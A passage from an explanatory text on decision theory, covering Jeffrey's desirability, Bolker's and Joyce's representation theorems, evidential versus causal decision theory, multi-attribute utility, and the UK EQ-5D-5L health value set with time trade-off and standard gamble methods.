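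She could also do the calculation in two stages. The two cases with friends have a total probability of 0.6, so "abroad with friends" has a desirability of (40.5 + 7.5)/0.6 = 80. "Abroad and lonely" has (4.5 + 3.5)/0.4 = 20. Moving is then worth 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20 = 56, as before. If she groups the cases by pay instead, good pay has a desirability of 75 and poor pay 27.5, and moving is again worth 0.6 × 75 + 0.4 × 27.5 = 56.

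This property is called *partition invariance*, and it holds however we group the cases. When she values "abroad with friends", she gives good pay a weight of 0.45/0.6 = 0.75. When she then values moving, she multiplies this weight by 0.6 and gets back the original 0.45. She can therefore describe her choice as coarsely as she likes, provided she values each description correctly.

She could easily make the mistake of valuing life abroad with friends by imagining a well-paid life and a badly paid one and taking the figure halfway between them. That method gives 70 for having friends and 22 for being lonely, so she would value moving at 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 22 = 50.8 and stay at home. She has overlooked that, if she makes friends, she is three times as likely to be well paid as badly paid. The same mistake gives a different total, 48.8, when she groups the cases by pay, because the halfway figures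 are then 60 and 32.

### Values that contain beliefs

The desirability of 80 for "abroad with friends" depends on what she believes about pay. Suppose she learns that the best employer in the area is closing, and her probability of good pay given that she has friends falls from 0.75 to 0.25. The desirability of living abroad with friends then falls to 0.25 × 90 + 0.75 × 50 = 60, although she wants friends and money as much as before. Someone who knew only the two desirabilities, 80 and 60, could not tell whether her desires or her beliefs had changed.

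To calculate expected utility, one usually values the consequences first and then weights them by their probabilities. These steps are separate only if the descriptions of the consequences are complete, meaning that they settle everything the agent cares about. "Abroad, with friends and good pay" is complete for this woman. Every way it could be true is worth 90 to her, so the average is 90 whatever the probabilities. To value a less complete description, she has to use some of her probabilities before she reaches the weighting step.

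We rarely describe consequences completely. Savage, for example, counted a refreshing swim with friends as a consequence. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, points out that the swimmer might get cramp, so how much he wants the swim depends on how likely he thinks that is. If he gets cramp he might drown, so the desirability of swimming and getting cramp depends on how likely he thinks he would then be to drown, and so on.

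Broome raises this as an objection to a proposal in welfare economics that he had once defended. On this proposal, a government should be guided by what people want but not by what they believe, so it should respect their preferences about outcomes but not necessarily those about uncertain prospects. But if every outcome we can describe is itself an uncertain prospect, the government cannot separate the two kinds of preference. Broome thinks the objection is strong but may not be conclusive, because complete possible worlds could serve as the outcomes.

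Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, calls the desirabilities of complete worlds an agent's *basic values*. A world can be true in only one way, so its desirability does not depend on any probabilities. If there are finitely many worlds w₁, w₂ and so on, with basic values V, then the desirability of any proposition that has some probability is

Des(A) = P(w₁ | A) V(w₁) + P(w₂ | A) V(w₂) + …

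Her desires enter this formula only through V and her beliefs only through P.

Jeffrey also thought of desirability as the value of news. He put the zero of the scale at a proposition bound to be true, such as "either I move or I don't", so good news has positive desirability and bad news has negative desirability. If the woman thinks she is as likely to go as to stay, the zero lies midway between 56 and 53, at 54.5, so moving scores 1.5 and staying scores −1.5. Once she is certain she will go, "I move abroad" is no longer news. According to Schwarz, we can either keep the old scale, on which it still scores 1.5, or shift the zero so that it scores 0. He compares arguing over which is correct to arguing over whether temperature is really in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

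The agent can choose some of the details that a description leaves open. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) study people who have not yet considered the different ways of carrying out an act. They assume that the value such a person places on the act now equals the value she expects to place on it after more careful thought. Suppose the woman has not thought about whether to live alone abroad or share a house. She expects one to prove worth 66 and the other 46, but she doesn't know which, and she thinks she is equally likely to do either. Moving is still worth 56 on average. But if she thinks first, she can choose the better arrangement and get 66.

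London and Mohseni prove that, under broad conditions, pausing to refine one's options like this has positive expected utility, ignoring the time it takes. Dividing the cases by pay had no such benefit, because she can't choose how much the job will pay.

### Bolker's theorem

Jeffrey's equation assumes that desirabilities and probabilities exist. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved that they do if the agent's preferences meet certain conditions. *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (Bolker, 1967) presents this result as a foundation for Jeffrey's theory.

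The agent ranks a collection of propositions. If the collection contains A and B, it also contains "not A" and "A or B". (Technically it must contain infinitely long disjunctions too.) She does not have to rank contradictions. The collection must also be *atomless*, which means that we can always split a proposition into more specific ones, for example according to how some coin would land. Her preferences must be complete, transitive and continuous. They must also satisfy two less familiar conditions:

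- *Averaging*: suppose A and B cannot both be true. If she prefers A to B, she ranks "A or B" strictly between them. If she is indifferent between A and B, "A or B" is exactly as desirable to her as each of them.
- *Impartiality*: suppose A and B cannot both be true and she is indifferent between them. Take a third proposition C that is incompatible with both and is either more or less desirable than they are. If she is indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C", she must remain indifferent when we replace C with any other proposition of this kind.

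Averaging is easy to accept. Moving abroad could hardly be better than both moving abroad with friends and moving abroad without them.

Impartiality is a condition on a test for equal probability. Suppose A and B each have a desirability of 50 and C has a desirability of 90, while A has a probability of 0.2 and B and C have 0.1 each. Then "A or C" has a desirability of (0.2 × 50 + 0.1 × 90)/0.3, or about 63, and "B or C" has a desirability of (0.1 × 50 + 0.1 × 90)/0.2, or 70. "B or C" is more desirable because B is less likely than A, so C makes up more of the disjunction's probability. If A and B were equally likely, the two disjunctions would be equally desirable. We can therefore test whether someone thinks A and B are equally likely by asking them to compare the disjunctions. Impartiality requires that the result not depend on which C we use.

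This explanation assumes that she weights desirabilities by probabilities, which is what the theorem is meant to establish. Jeffrey admitted the weakness: "The axiom is there because we need it." Broome replies on his behalf that Savage's postulate about bets and prizes, which serves the same purpose, is no better justified. Bolker (1998), in notes for a symposium on *The Logic of Decision*, describes impartiality as a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles".

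Bolker proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy all these conditions, there are probabilities and desirabilities that obey Jeffrey's equation, and she prefers A to B exactly when A has the higher desirability. The theorem provides two quantities for each proposition. One is its probability P(A), and the other, N(A), is in effect its probability multiplied by its desirability. Both are additive, so if A and B cannot both be true, we find the values for "A or B" by adding those for A and B. We define desirability as N(A)/P(A), which gives

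Des(A or B) = [N(A) + N(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)] = [P(A) Des(A) + P(B) Des(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

This is Jeffrey's equation for two cases.

The theorem does not require the agent to rank constant acts or any of the other contradictory acts in Savage's theory. It also does not assume the independence axiom. Averaging is a much weaker requirement than independence, because independence covers mixtures of prospects in any proportions, while in "A or B" each proposition keeps the probability the agent already gives it. Steele and Stefánsson note that averaging does not directly conflict with the Allais choices. The two ways of winning nothing are different propositions, so Jeffrey's theory, like Savage's, can count those choices as a mistake only if it limits how finely outcomes are distinguished.

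### Two sets of numbers for the same preferences

Savage's theorem gives the agent a unique set of probabilities and an interval scale of utility. Bolker's usually gives her neither. To see why, suppose the woman has decided to move, so that the four cases are the only possibilities. We subtract 56 from each desirability to put the zero at the average. We then pick a number c, multiply each probability by 1 + c × Des, and divide each desirability by the same amount. With c = 0.02, the numbers change as follows:

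| | Old probability | Old desirability | New probability | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends, good pay | 0.45 | 34 | 0.756 | 20.2 |
| Friends, poor pay | 0.15 | −6 | 0.132 | −6.8 |
| Lonely, good pay | 0.15 | −26 | 0.072 | −54.2 |
| Lonely, poor pay | 0.25 | −42 | 0.040 | −262.5 |

The new probabilities still add up to 1, and every proposition keeps its place in her ranking. For example, the desirability of having friends changes from 24 to 16.2 and that of good pay from 19 to 13.8, so she still prefers having friends. But the two sets of numbers describe different states of mind. In the first, she thinks she has a one in four chance of ending up lonely and badly paid, and that this would be fairly bad. In the second, she thinks the chance is one in twenty-five, but that it would be a catastrophe. Probability times desirability is −10.5 in both cases. The two sets also differ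 on whether she is more likely to be badly paid and lonely or badly paid with friends.

Savage could distinguish them with a gamble in which a fair coin decides whether she gets the best of the four cases or the worst. This gamble is worth (34 − 42)/2 = −4 on the old numbers, which is better than being lonely with good pay, but about −121 on the new numbers, which is worse. However, a coin toss does not determine whether anyone makes friends, so she would have to imagine that it did in order to rank the gamble.

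She could instead consider the proposition "the coin lands heads and I get the best case, or it lands tails and I get the worst". The two cases would then keep their own probabilities, in a ratio of 0.45 to 0.25, so her answer would not help us choose between the two sets of numbers. As Broome explains, Savage's theory determines probabilities and utilities more tightly because it uses preferences about impossible gambles as data. Jeffrey thought the main advantage of his own theory was that it does not use such preferences.

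The choice of c is limited because the new probabilities must be positive. If one possibility had a desirability of −60, then c = 0.02 would multiply its probability by −0.2. The wider the range of desirabilities, the closer c has to be to zero. If the range has no limit above or below, c must be zero, which makes the probabilities unique and desirability an interval scale. Other theories rule out unlimited utilities, because such utilities would let us construct a gamble of infinite value like the St Petersburg game. Jeffrey's theory permits them, because it does not let us assign probabilities to prizes at will. But Broome finds it unclear what distinguishes the preferences of someone with unlimited desirabilities, so it would be hard to tell whether anyone has them.

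Steele and Stefánsson suggest that this looseness helps to explain why few economists have taken up Jeffrey's theory, since economists tend to distrust claims about a person's beliefs and desires that the person's preferences can't settle. Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, rejects the demand that preferences settle every such claim. He thinks it is a mistake to reduce the laws of rational belief to the laws of rational desire.

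To remedy this, Joyce adds a second ranking, which orders propositions by how confident the agent is in them. For example, we can tell the two sets of numbers apart by asking the woman whether she thinks she is more likely to be badly paid and lonely or badly paid with friends. An axiom called Coherence connects this ranking to her preferences. Suppose X₁ and Y₁ are equally desirable, and X₂ and Y₂ are equally desirable but less so than X₁ and Y₁. Suppose also that X₁ and X₂ cannot both be true, and neither can Y₁ and Y₂. If she thinks X₂ and Y₂ are equally likely, she must prefer "X₁ or X₂" to "Y₁ or Y₂" exactly when she is more confident in X₁ than in Y₁. With suitable conditions on both rankings, only one set of probabilities fits, and desirability is on an interval scale.

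Bradley gets the same result by adding conditionals, such as "if I move, I will be lonely", to the propositions that the agent ranks, and assuming some axioms about them. His remedy relies only on preferences, which may make it more attractive to economists, but it requires the agent to have preferences about many conditionals. Joyce's remedy requires us to trust what the agent tells us about her confidence. That seems a smaller demand, since people often know which of two things they think more likely without having considered how much they want either.

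### Does the theory need complete worlds?

Schwarz's basic values belong to complete worlds, but Bolker's theorem uses an atomless collection of propositions, where we can always add another detail, so no proposition describes just one world. Broome infers that no proposition in such a collection has a desirability independent of probabilities, which is slightly too strong. If we can split "friends and good pay" only by facts that the woman doesn't care about, such as how a coin lands, every part of it is worth 90 and the probabilities make no difference. Still, Bolker's theorem doesn't require any such propositions. An agent can satisfy its conditions by valuing ordinary descriptions directly, without deriving their values from anything more basic.

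*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (Abram Demski, 2020) argues that it is better to think of agents as valuing partly described consequences. Demski criticises the view that a rational agent has a computable utility function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns a number. If the universe is made of quarks and the agent cares about beauty, such a function would have to detect beauty in an arrangement of quarks. He also argues that the view excludes some simple preferences.

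In his example, you can press a button on any day you like. Pressing it is worth 10 whenever you do it, and never pressing it is worth −10. We can write each world as an endless string of digits, with a 1 for the day you press the button and a 0 for every other day. A program could look for a 1 and return 10 when it finds one, but if the string contains only zeros, it will search forever. No program can compute the utility of every world, because none can rule out a 1 further along the string.

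You can nevertheless value the propositions you need in order to choose. Suppose you think there is a ½ probability that you will never press the button, ¼ that you will press it on the first day, ⅛ on the second, and so on. At the start, your prospects are worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 10 = 0. If you haven't pressed it after the first day, the probability that you ever will is ⅓, and your prospects are worth about −3.3. If you still haven't after two days, these figures are ⅕ and −6. Pressing the button now is worth 10, so you should press it.

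A reviewer of Demski's essay replied that this works only because the probabilities are convenient. Suppose instead that someone picks a computer program at random by tossing coins, and a machine will press the button on day n if the program stops after n steps. We can compute the probability that the machine presses the button within any given number of days. But the probability that it *ever* presses the button is the probability that a random program eventually stops, known as Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute. Valuing propositions instead of worlds would not help an agent who had to value leaving the button to the machine.

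The reviewer also doubted that we need uncomputable utilities, and complained that the theory does not explain what language an agent's propositions are in. Demski later said that he had combined three points for illustration: we can define beliefs without worlds, we can define values without them too, and an uncomputable utility function seems less strange if the agent never has to use it. Bolker's theorem supports the first two points whatever we conclude about the button. The third holds for some beliefs but not others.

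Worlds, or at least descriptions that settle everything the agent cares about, are still useful for separating her desires from her beliefs. The woman can decide without separating them, since she only has to compare 56 with 53. But a government that wanted to respect people's desires while correcting their false beliefs would need something like Schwarz's basic values.

### Conditional or causal probabilities

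Jeffrey's equation uses probabilities given the act, so the act can affect how likely the various cases are. Savage's theory requires states that are independent of the act. Steele and Stefánsson consider a smoker who is deciding whether to quit. It would be natural for her to divide the possibilities by how long she will live. Jeffrey's theory allows this, but Savage's doesn't, because smoking shortens life. On Savage's theory she would have to use something else, such as how her body tends to react to smoke.

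However, a conditional probability also reflects correlations that the act does not cause. Suppose the woman with the job offer thinks she is equally likely to be sociable or shy. Her chance of making friends abroad is 0.8 if she is sociable and 0.2 if she is shy. But sociable people are more inclined to move abroad, so learning that she was going to move would raise her probability of being sociable to ⅔. Given that she moves, her probability of making friends is therefore ⅔ × 0.8 + ⅓ × 0.2 = 0.6, the figure in the original example.

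Yet moving will not make her more sociable. If we leave the probability that she is sociable at ½, her chance of making friends abroad is 0.5 and moving is worth 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 20 = 50, so she should stay at home. This assumes that her sociability affects her pay only through her friendships and doesn't affect the value of staying at home. *Evidential decision theory* uses the conditional probability and recommends moving, while *causal decision theory* uses the probability that the act would bring about the result and recommends staying.

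The standard example of this conflict is Newcomb's problem. In Briggs's version, a predictor who is 90% accurate hands you a closed box and offers you an open one that contains $1,000. If she predicted that you would refuse the open box, she put $1 million in the closed one, and if she predicted that you would take it, she left the closed one empty. Suppose she is equally accurate whatever you choose, and each dollar is worth one unit of utility. Given that you refuse the open box, your expected utility is 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000. Given that you take it, your expected utility is 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000. But the closed box is already either full or empty. If x is the probability that it is full, refusing has a causal expected utility of 1,000,000x and taking has 1,000,000x + 1,000, so causal decision theorists take the open box.

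The two theories agree when the agent's choice gives her no evidence about which state is actual, provided that the act and the state together determine the consequence. For example, a woman who already knew how sociable she was would get the same answer from both theories.

Conditional probabilities also pose a problem because they require the agent to assign a probability to her own act. Briggs reports that the philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi think someone who is still deciding should not do this. Joyce considers a problem that arises after the decision. Once the woman is certain that she will move, staying has a probability of zero, and Jeffrey's equation leaves its desirability undefined. But she may still want to say that she is moving because it is better than staying. Joyce therefore uses a more general kind of conditional probability that can exist even when the condition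 has a probability of zero.

Broome thinks problems like Newcomb's are common in practice. In one of his examples, a government is deciding whether to expand the money supply. Expanding is better whatever the public expects. If people expect no expansion, expanding increases employment, and if they expect expansion, expanding causes inflation but avoids a depression. But people usually predict the government's choice correctly, so expanding will probably lead to inflation and holding back will probably change nothing. Weighting the outcomes by their conditional probabilities therefore favours holding back, although most economists who have discussed the case think the government should expand.

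Broome accepts that this may be a good objection to Jeffrey's theory as a theory of *decision*, but not as a theory of *valuation*. Citizens would be right to welcome news that the government was going to hold back, since it would mean there would probably be no inflation. Jeffrey's desirability measures how welcome such news would be, which is separate from what the government should do.

Joyce argues that evidential and causal theorists agree about value and disagree only about how to suppose that an agent performs an act. He proves a representation theorem that applies to both theories. As Schwarz explains, both sides can start with the same basic values for worlds. Evidential theorists then weight each world by its probability given the act, while causal theorists weight it by the probability that it would be actual if the agent performed the act. For the woman with the job offer, both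 sides use 90, 50, 30 and 14 for the four complete descriptions. They disagree only about "I move abroad", which is worth 56 to her as news and 50 as something to do.

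## Consequences with several features that matter

The woman with the job offer abroad could value her four complete descriptions one at a time because she cared about only two things, each with two possible outcomes. Most consequences have more features, and the number of combinations rises quickly. Five features with five levels each give 5⁵ = 3,125 complete descriptions. If the best is worth 1 and the worst 0, valuing the rest would take 3,123 standard-gamble questions.

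Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa explain how to shorten the task in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), the classic text on *multi-attribute utility*. We score each feature on its own scale and then combine the scores with a formula. Which formula is correct depends on how the features interact in the agent's preferences, and a few well-chosen questions can settle that. (The method assumes that enough of one feature can make up for a shortage of another, which some people deny in certain cases.)

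### Three kinds of independence

Suppose a graduate is comparing jobs that differ only in pay, from £25,000 to £65,000 a year, and in holiday, from 20 to 50 days. Each of Keeney and Raiffa's three conditions corresponds to a question we could ask her.

| Condition | Question | It holds if |
|---|---|---|
| Pay is *preferentially independent* of holiday | With 20 days' holiday, would you rather earn £40,000 or £50,000? And with 50 days? | her ranking of salaries is the same whatever the holiday |
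| Pay is *utility independent* of holiday | With 20 days' holiday, what certain salary is as good as an even chance of £25,000 or £65,000? And with 50 days? | she names the same salary whatever the holiday |
| Pay and holiday are *additively independent* | Would you rather toss a coin between the best of both and the worst of both, or between the two mixed jobs (best pay with least holiday, worst pay with most holiday)? | she is indifferent |

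Both coin tosses in the last question give her an even chance of the best pay and an even chance of the most holiday. They differ only in which level of pay comes with which amount of holiday. Strictly, additive independence requires her to be indifferent in every such comparison, not only the one that uses the best and worst levels.

Additive independence implies utility independence, which implies preferential independence because a guaranteed salary is a gamble with one prize. The reverse does not hold, as the case of Mr Smith, the surgeon whose wife may die in an operation, shows. If he would become an ascetic after her death and want less money instead of more, money is not even preferentially independent of her survival. Suppose instead that he would always want more money but would become more cautious after her death, so that x dollars have a utility of x if she lives and √x if she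 dies. An even chance of $100 or nothing is then worth $50 to him if she lives and $25 if she dies, so money is preferentially independent of her survival but not utility independent of it.

If her death would simply halve his enjoyment of money, that gamble is worth $50 to him whether she lives or dies, and money is utility independent of her survival. But additive independence still fails, because he would rather have an even chance of "she lives and I get $100" or "she dies and I get nothing" than an even chance of "she lives and I get nothing" or "she dies and I get $100".

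### Combining the scores

Suppose that, for the graduate, pay and holiday are each utility independent of the other. We can then use standard gambles to score salaries from 0 to 1 while holding her holiday fixed, and the scores will be the same whatever amount of holiday we choose. We call this score u₁, and we score holiday in the same way to get u₂.

We can combine the two scales by asking her two more questions. Let the job with the worst pay and least holiday have a utility of 0, and the job with the best pay and most holiday a utility of 1. She is indifferent between a gamble with a 50% chance of the best job and a 50% chance of the worst, and a job with the best pay but the least holiday. The utility of the job with the best pay but the least holiday, which we call k₁, is therefore 0.5. She is also indifferent between a 30% chance of the best job (otherwise the worst) and a job with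 the worst pay but the most holiday, so the utility of the latter, k₂, is 0.3.

These answers determine the utility of every other job. If we fix the holiday, utility independence means that a job's utility changes in a straight line as its pay score goes from 0 to 1. At the worst pay, the job is worth k₂u₂. At the best pay, it is worth k₁ with the least holiday and 1 with the most, so in general it is worth k₁ + (1 − k₁)u₂. A job with a pay score of u₁ is a fraction u₁ of the way from the first value to the second:

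u = k₂u₂ + u₁[k₁ + (1 − k₁)u₂ − k₂u₂] = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂

Keeney and Raiffa write the last coefficient as k·k₁·k₂, which gives the usual form

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + k·k₁·k₂·u₁u₂

For the graduate, the last coefficient is 1 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, so k is 0.2/(0.5 × 0.3), or about 1.33. A job that scores 0.5 on both features is worth 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.45.

If k were 0, the last term would vanish and we could just add the weighted scores. We can use the coin tosses to check whether it is. An even chance of the job that is best on both features or the job that is worst on both has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. An even chance of the two mixed jobs has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.4. She prefers the first, so the features are not additively independent. Going from the least holiday to the most adds 0.3 to the utility of a job with the worst pay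 but 0.5 to the utility of a job with the best pay, perhaps because she would have money to travel.

Simple adding would therefore misstate her preferences, even when there is no risk. A job that scores 0.6 on both features is worth 0.3 + 0.18 + 0.072 = 0.552 to her, so she prefers it to a job with the best pay and the least holiday, which is worth 0.5. Without the last term, 0.072, the first job would get only 0.48 and she would choose the wrong one. Scaling the weights up to 0.625 and 0.375, so that they add up to 1, doesn't help, because the job she prefers would then get 0.6 and the other 0.625.

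The woman with the job offer abroad has preferences of the same kind. An even chance of her best and worst cases is worth (90 + 14)/2 = 52, while an even chance of the two mixed cases is worth (50 + 30)/2 = 40. When one feature can substitute for the other, k is negative. Someone who wants green space might value a house with a garden at 0.7 and one beside a park at 0.6, on a scale where a house with both is worth 1. Then k is −0.3/0.42, or about −0.71, and they would rather be sure of getting one or the other than take an even chance of getting both or neither.

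The constants k₁ and k₂ depend on the range of jobs we consider, so they don't simply measure how important pay and holiday are to the graduate. Suppose she learns that no employer will offer her a pay score above 0.5. The best available job is now worth 0.25 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.65 on the old scale. If we rescale so that this job is worth 1, k₁ becomes 0.25/0.65, or 0.38, and k₂ becomes 0.3/0.65, or 0.46. Holiday now has the larger constant, although her preferences between jobs haven't changed. If an adviser asks her to rate the "importance" of pay without stating a range, the question has no definite answer.

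The same approach works for more features if every group of them is utility independent of the rest. For five features with five levels each, we need three intermediate scores per feature and five constants, which takes 20 questions instead of 3,123.

### Health in five words and five levels

Health economists face this task. The EQ-5D is a questionnaire that describes a person's health on five dimensions: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. In the current adult version, the EQ-5D-5L, each dimension has five levels, from no problems to extreme problems or being unable to do something. A five-digit code summarises the answers, giving 3,125 possible states. In state 21143, for example, someone has slight problems with walking, none with self-care or usual activities, severe pain, and moderate anxiety or depression.

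A *value set* assigns each health state a number, with full health at 1 and being dead at 0. In its *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026), the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on treatments, explains how it uses these numbers. Multiplying the value of a state by the years someone spends in it gives *quality-adjusted life years*, or QALYs, so two years in a state worth 0.5 count as much as one year in full health. NICE then compares the extra cost of a treatment with the extra QALYs it brings.

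Researchers usually obtain the values with the *time trade-off* method. An interviewer describes a health state and asks the participant to imagine living in it for ten years and then dying. The interviewer then finds the shorter time in full health that the participant considers equally good. If that time is seven years, the state has a value of 7/10 = 0.7.

Some participants would rather die at once than spend ten years in the state. For them the interviewer adds ten years of full health before the ten years in the state, and again asks how many years of full health alone would be as good. If the answer is six, the value of the state, v, satisfies 10 + 10v = 6, so v is −0.4. If a participant would give up all the healthy years too, the value is −1, the lowest the task can record.

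The current UK value set comes from Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues' *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, which reports 1,200 interviews with a representative sample of adults. According to a plain-language summary of the paper, the interviews took place between January and September 2023 and each participant valued ten states. Together they valued 102 states, about 3% of the total. Each participant then saw the ranking their answers implied and could mark any answers they would reconsider, which the researchers excluded.

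A statistical model supplies the other values. The team's earlier protocol, *UK Valuation of EQ-5D-5L* (2023), specifies an additive model. In such a model, each level below "no problems" on each dimension has its own deduction, 20 in all, and the researchers choose the deductions that best fit the participants' answers. If slight problems with walking took off 0.05, severe pain 0.25 and moderate anxiety 0.06, state 21143 would be worth 0.64, whether or not anyone had valued it. Rowen and colleagues chose a random effects Tobit model. "Random effects" allows for some people giving higher values than others to every state. "Tobit" means the model treats an answer of −1 as "−1 or lower".

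The resulting values run from 1 down to −0.567 for the worst level on every dimension, with an average of 0.322 across all 3,125 states (Biz, Alava and Wailoo, 2026, *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*). Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026), in *EQ-5D population norms for England*, applied these values to 7,169 people in a 2017 health survey and found that only 1.2% were in a state worth less than 0, while 44.6% reported no problems.

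An earlier value set for England, published in 2018, used the same questionnaire but gave the worst state a value of only −0.285. That study combined the time trade-off with a task in which people chose between pairs of states, and NICE declined to use it because of concerns about its data and modelling. Cheng and colleagues found that the two sets give nearly the same average for the whole population, 0.891 and 0.885. The gap was larger for people who called their own health very bad, whose average was 0.243 under the UK set and 0.313 under the English one.

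These differences affect which treatments look worth paying for. Until August 2026, NICE used values from interviews in the early 1990s, based on a three-level version of the questionnaire. The new values are mostly higher and closer together. Suppose a treatment takes people from a state with an old value of 0.4 to one with an old value of 0.7, and the new values are 0.6 and 0.8. Each year of relief now counts for 0.2 instead of 0.3, but each extra year of life in the untreated state counts for 0.6 instead of 0.4.

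Biz and colleagues recalculated 39 past NICE decisions with the new values. The QALYs gained from cancer medicines rose by an average of 12.5%. For medicines that relieved other conditions without lengthening life, such as treatments for migraine and eczema, the QALYs gained fell by 37.5% and the cost of each QALY rose by 61.4%. *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from the health economics research organisation OHE, observes that anxiety and usual activities now carry more weight, and mobility and self-care less. It adds that the new wording and interview method, rather than a change in what people want, may explain part of the shift.

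The value set also averages the answers of 1,200 people who disagree, rather than giving the values of a single agent. This averaging assumes that the distance from being dead to full health is the same for everyone, which neither time trade-offs nor standard gambles can support.

### Where the two methods disagree

We could also value ten years in a health state by a standard gamble between ten healthy years and immediate death. In theory the time trade-off should give the same number, but the standard gamble usually gives a higher one. *The time horizon matters* reports a study in which 101 people valued three health states by both methods over a ten-year horizon.

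| State | Standard gamble | Time trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Moderate | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Severe | 0.44 | 0.39 |

In an earlier phase of *The time horizon matters*, with at most 35 people, the gaps were between 0.04 and 0.10.

*A new explanation for the difference between time trade-off utilities and standard gamble utilities* (Bleichrodt, 2002) starts from a utility function with two features. The utility of T years in health state Q is H(Q) × G(T), where H measures the quality of the health state and G measures the worth of the years. The scores are multiplied because quality and length of life are far from additively independent. For example, perfect health is worth nothing to someone with no time left to live. Length of life isn't even preferentially independent of health, since more years are better in most states but worse in a state that is worse than being dead.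 The product can still represent this, because a negative H reverses the ranking of the years.

In the standard gamble, the number of years is the same on both sides, so G cancels and H(Q) equals the chance of full health that the person names. In the time trade-off the years differ, so H(Q) = T₂/T₁ only if every year is worth the same, and many people value the next few years more than distant ones. Suppose G is the square root of the number of years, the true value of the state is 0.8, and T₁ is ten years. Then T₂ years in full health are as good as ten years in the state when √T₂ = 0.8 × √10, so T₂ = 6.4. The time trade-off gives 0.64, while the standard gamble gives the correct 0.8.

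If this were the whole explanation, we should always use the standard gamble. But Bleichrodt argues that people also depart from expected utility in ways that distort both methods:

- *Probability weighting.* People tend to treat large probabilities as smaller than they are. If someone is indifferent at a probability of 0.70 but weighs it as 0.55, the state is worth only 0.55 to her. This usually pushes standard gamble values up and doesn't affect the time trade-off, which involves no risk.
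- *Loss aversion.* People take the health state as their starting point and dislike losses from it more than they like gains. They are then reluctant to give up years or to risk death, which pushes both values up.
- *Scale compatibility.* People give extra weight to whatever they are answering in. In the time trade-off this is years, so they give up fewer of them and the value rises. The effect on the standard gamble could go either way.

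So the standard gamble mostly gives values that are too high, while the time trade-off's errors can be in either direction and may partly cancel out. This would explain why several earlier studies found that time trade-off values fit people's preferences about health better, even though the standard gamble makes fewer assumptions about how people value time. The standard gamble had the same problem with Buchak's agent, where it measured her feelings about risk as well as her desire for money.

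In *QALYs without bias?* (2019), Lipman, Brouwer and Attema tested the explanation on 99 students in Rotterdam. They measured each student's loss aversion, probability weighting and valuation of future years, and used these to correct the student's answers for three health states. The two methods gave significantly different values before the correction, and the differences disappeared after it. This is good evidence that Bleichrodt found the right causes, at least for students and for health states much better than being dead. It doesn't show that the corrected values are the true ones, because both corrections rely on the same psychological theory. In *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade‐off* (2022), Lipman, Attema and Versteegh applied corrections to the form of time trade-off that allows for states worse than being dead, with 150 members of the public.

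*The time horizon matters* also reports a result that is harder to correct for. When participants considered their average life expectancy instead of ten years, the standard gamble value of the severe state fell from 0.44 to 0.36. Curvature in G can't explain this, because G cancels. If health were utility independent of length of life, the value of a state would be the same for any number of years. This was nearly true of the mild and moderate states, whose values fell by 0.01 and 0.02. People may be able to tolerate a severe condition for ten years but not for forty, in which case no single value for the state will fit both durations.

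### Wholes that are not the sum of their parts

The philosopher G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts, and he called such wholes organic unities. He thought that a beautiful object nobody ever sees has little value, and so does mere awareness, but that someone's awareness of a beautiful object may be very good. Moore was writing about what is good in itself, not about what a person wants. But anyone whose desires follow Moore's judgements will prefer an even chance of both beauty and awareness or neither to an even chance of beauty alone or awareness alone.

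Moore's principle is therefore inconsistent with additive independence. But utility independence may still hold, in which case we can score the parts separately. Moore held that the value of a thing *on the whole* is the sum of the values of its parts plus a further value that it has *as a whole*. The graduate's formula has the same structure, since her best job is worth 0.5 for the pay, 0.3 for the holiday and 0.2 for having them together.

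Pleasure usually makes a situation better, but many people think that a torturer's pleasure in his work makes the situation worse. If so, whether more pleasure is better depends on what the person takes pleasure in. Pleasure is then not preferentially independent of its object, so the two stronger conditions fail as well. A formula with a product might still fit, as it does for years spent in a very bad state, but the independence conditions no longer guarantee that it will.

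Keeney and Raiffa advise looking for better features in such cases. For example, we could replace "pleasure" with "pleasure in good things" and "pleasure in cruelty", and score them separately. If we have to do this for every combination, we save no work and might as well value each consequence as a whole. Expected utility theory permits that, since a standard gamble compares complete consequences without requiring separate values for their parts. Organic unities are thus an objection to scoring features separately, not to expected utility theory, and they matter most when there are too many consequences to value each one as a whole.

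Health is such a case, because about 3,000 of the values in the UK set depend on adding. There is some evidence that adding is wrong. The old UK set took an extra 0.269 off any state with at least one extreme problem, however many there were. Becoming unable to walk therefore lowered the value less for someone already in extreme pain than for someone otherwise well. The extra deduction applies half the time in a gamble with an even chance of both problems or neither, but always in a gamble with an even chance of one or the other. This difference alone makes the first gamble better by about 0.13. The graduate's preferences have the same pattern.

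In their protocol, Rowen and colleagues reply that they know of no evidence that a value set needs interactions between particular levels of different dimensions, and that estimating all of them would require people to value an unmanageable number of states. They also planned to test a term like the old one for people with several severe problems. But they acknowledge that they did not select the 102 states to detect interactions between particular levels, so a lack of evidence for them counts for less. Cheng and colleagues mention critics who ask whether anyone has adequately checked the values estimated for states outside the sample. One way to check would be to have new participants value some of these states, especially those with several severe problems, and compare their answers with the model's predictions.

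## Whether desirability comes before preference

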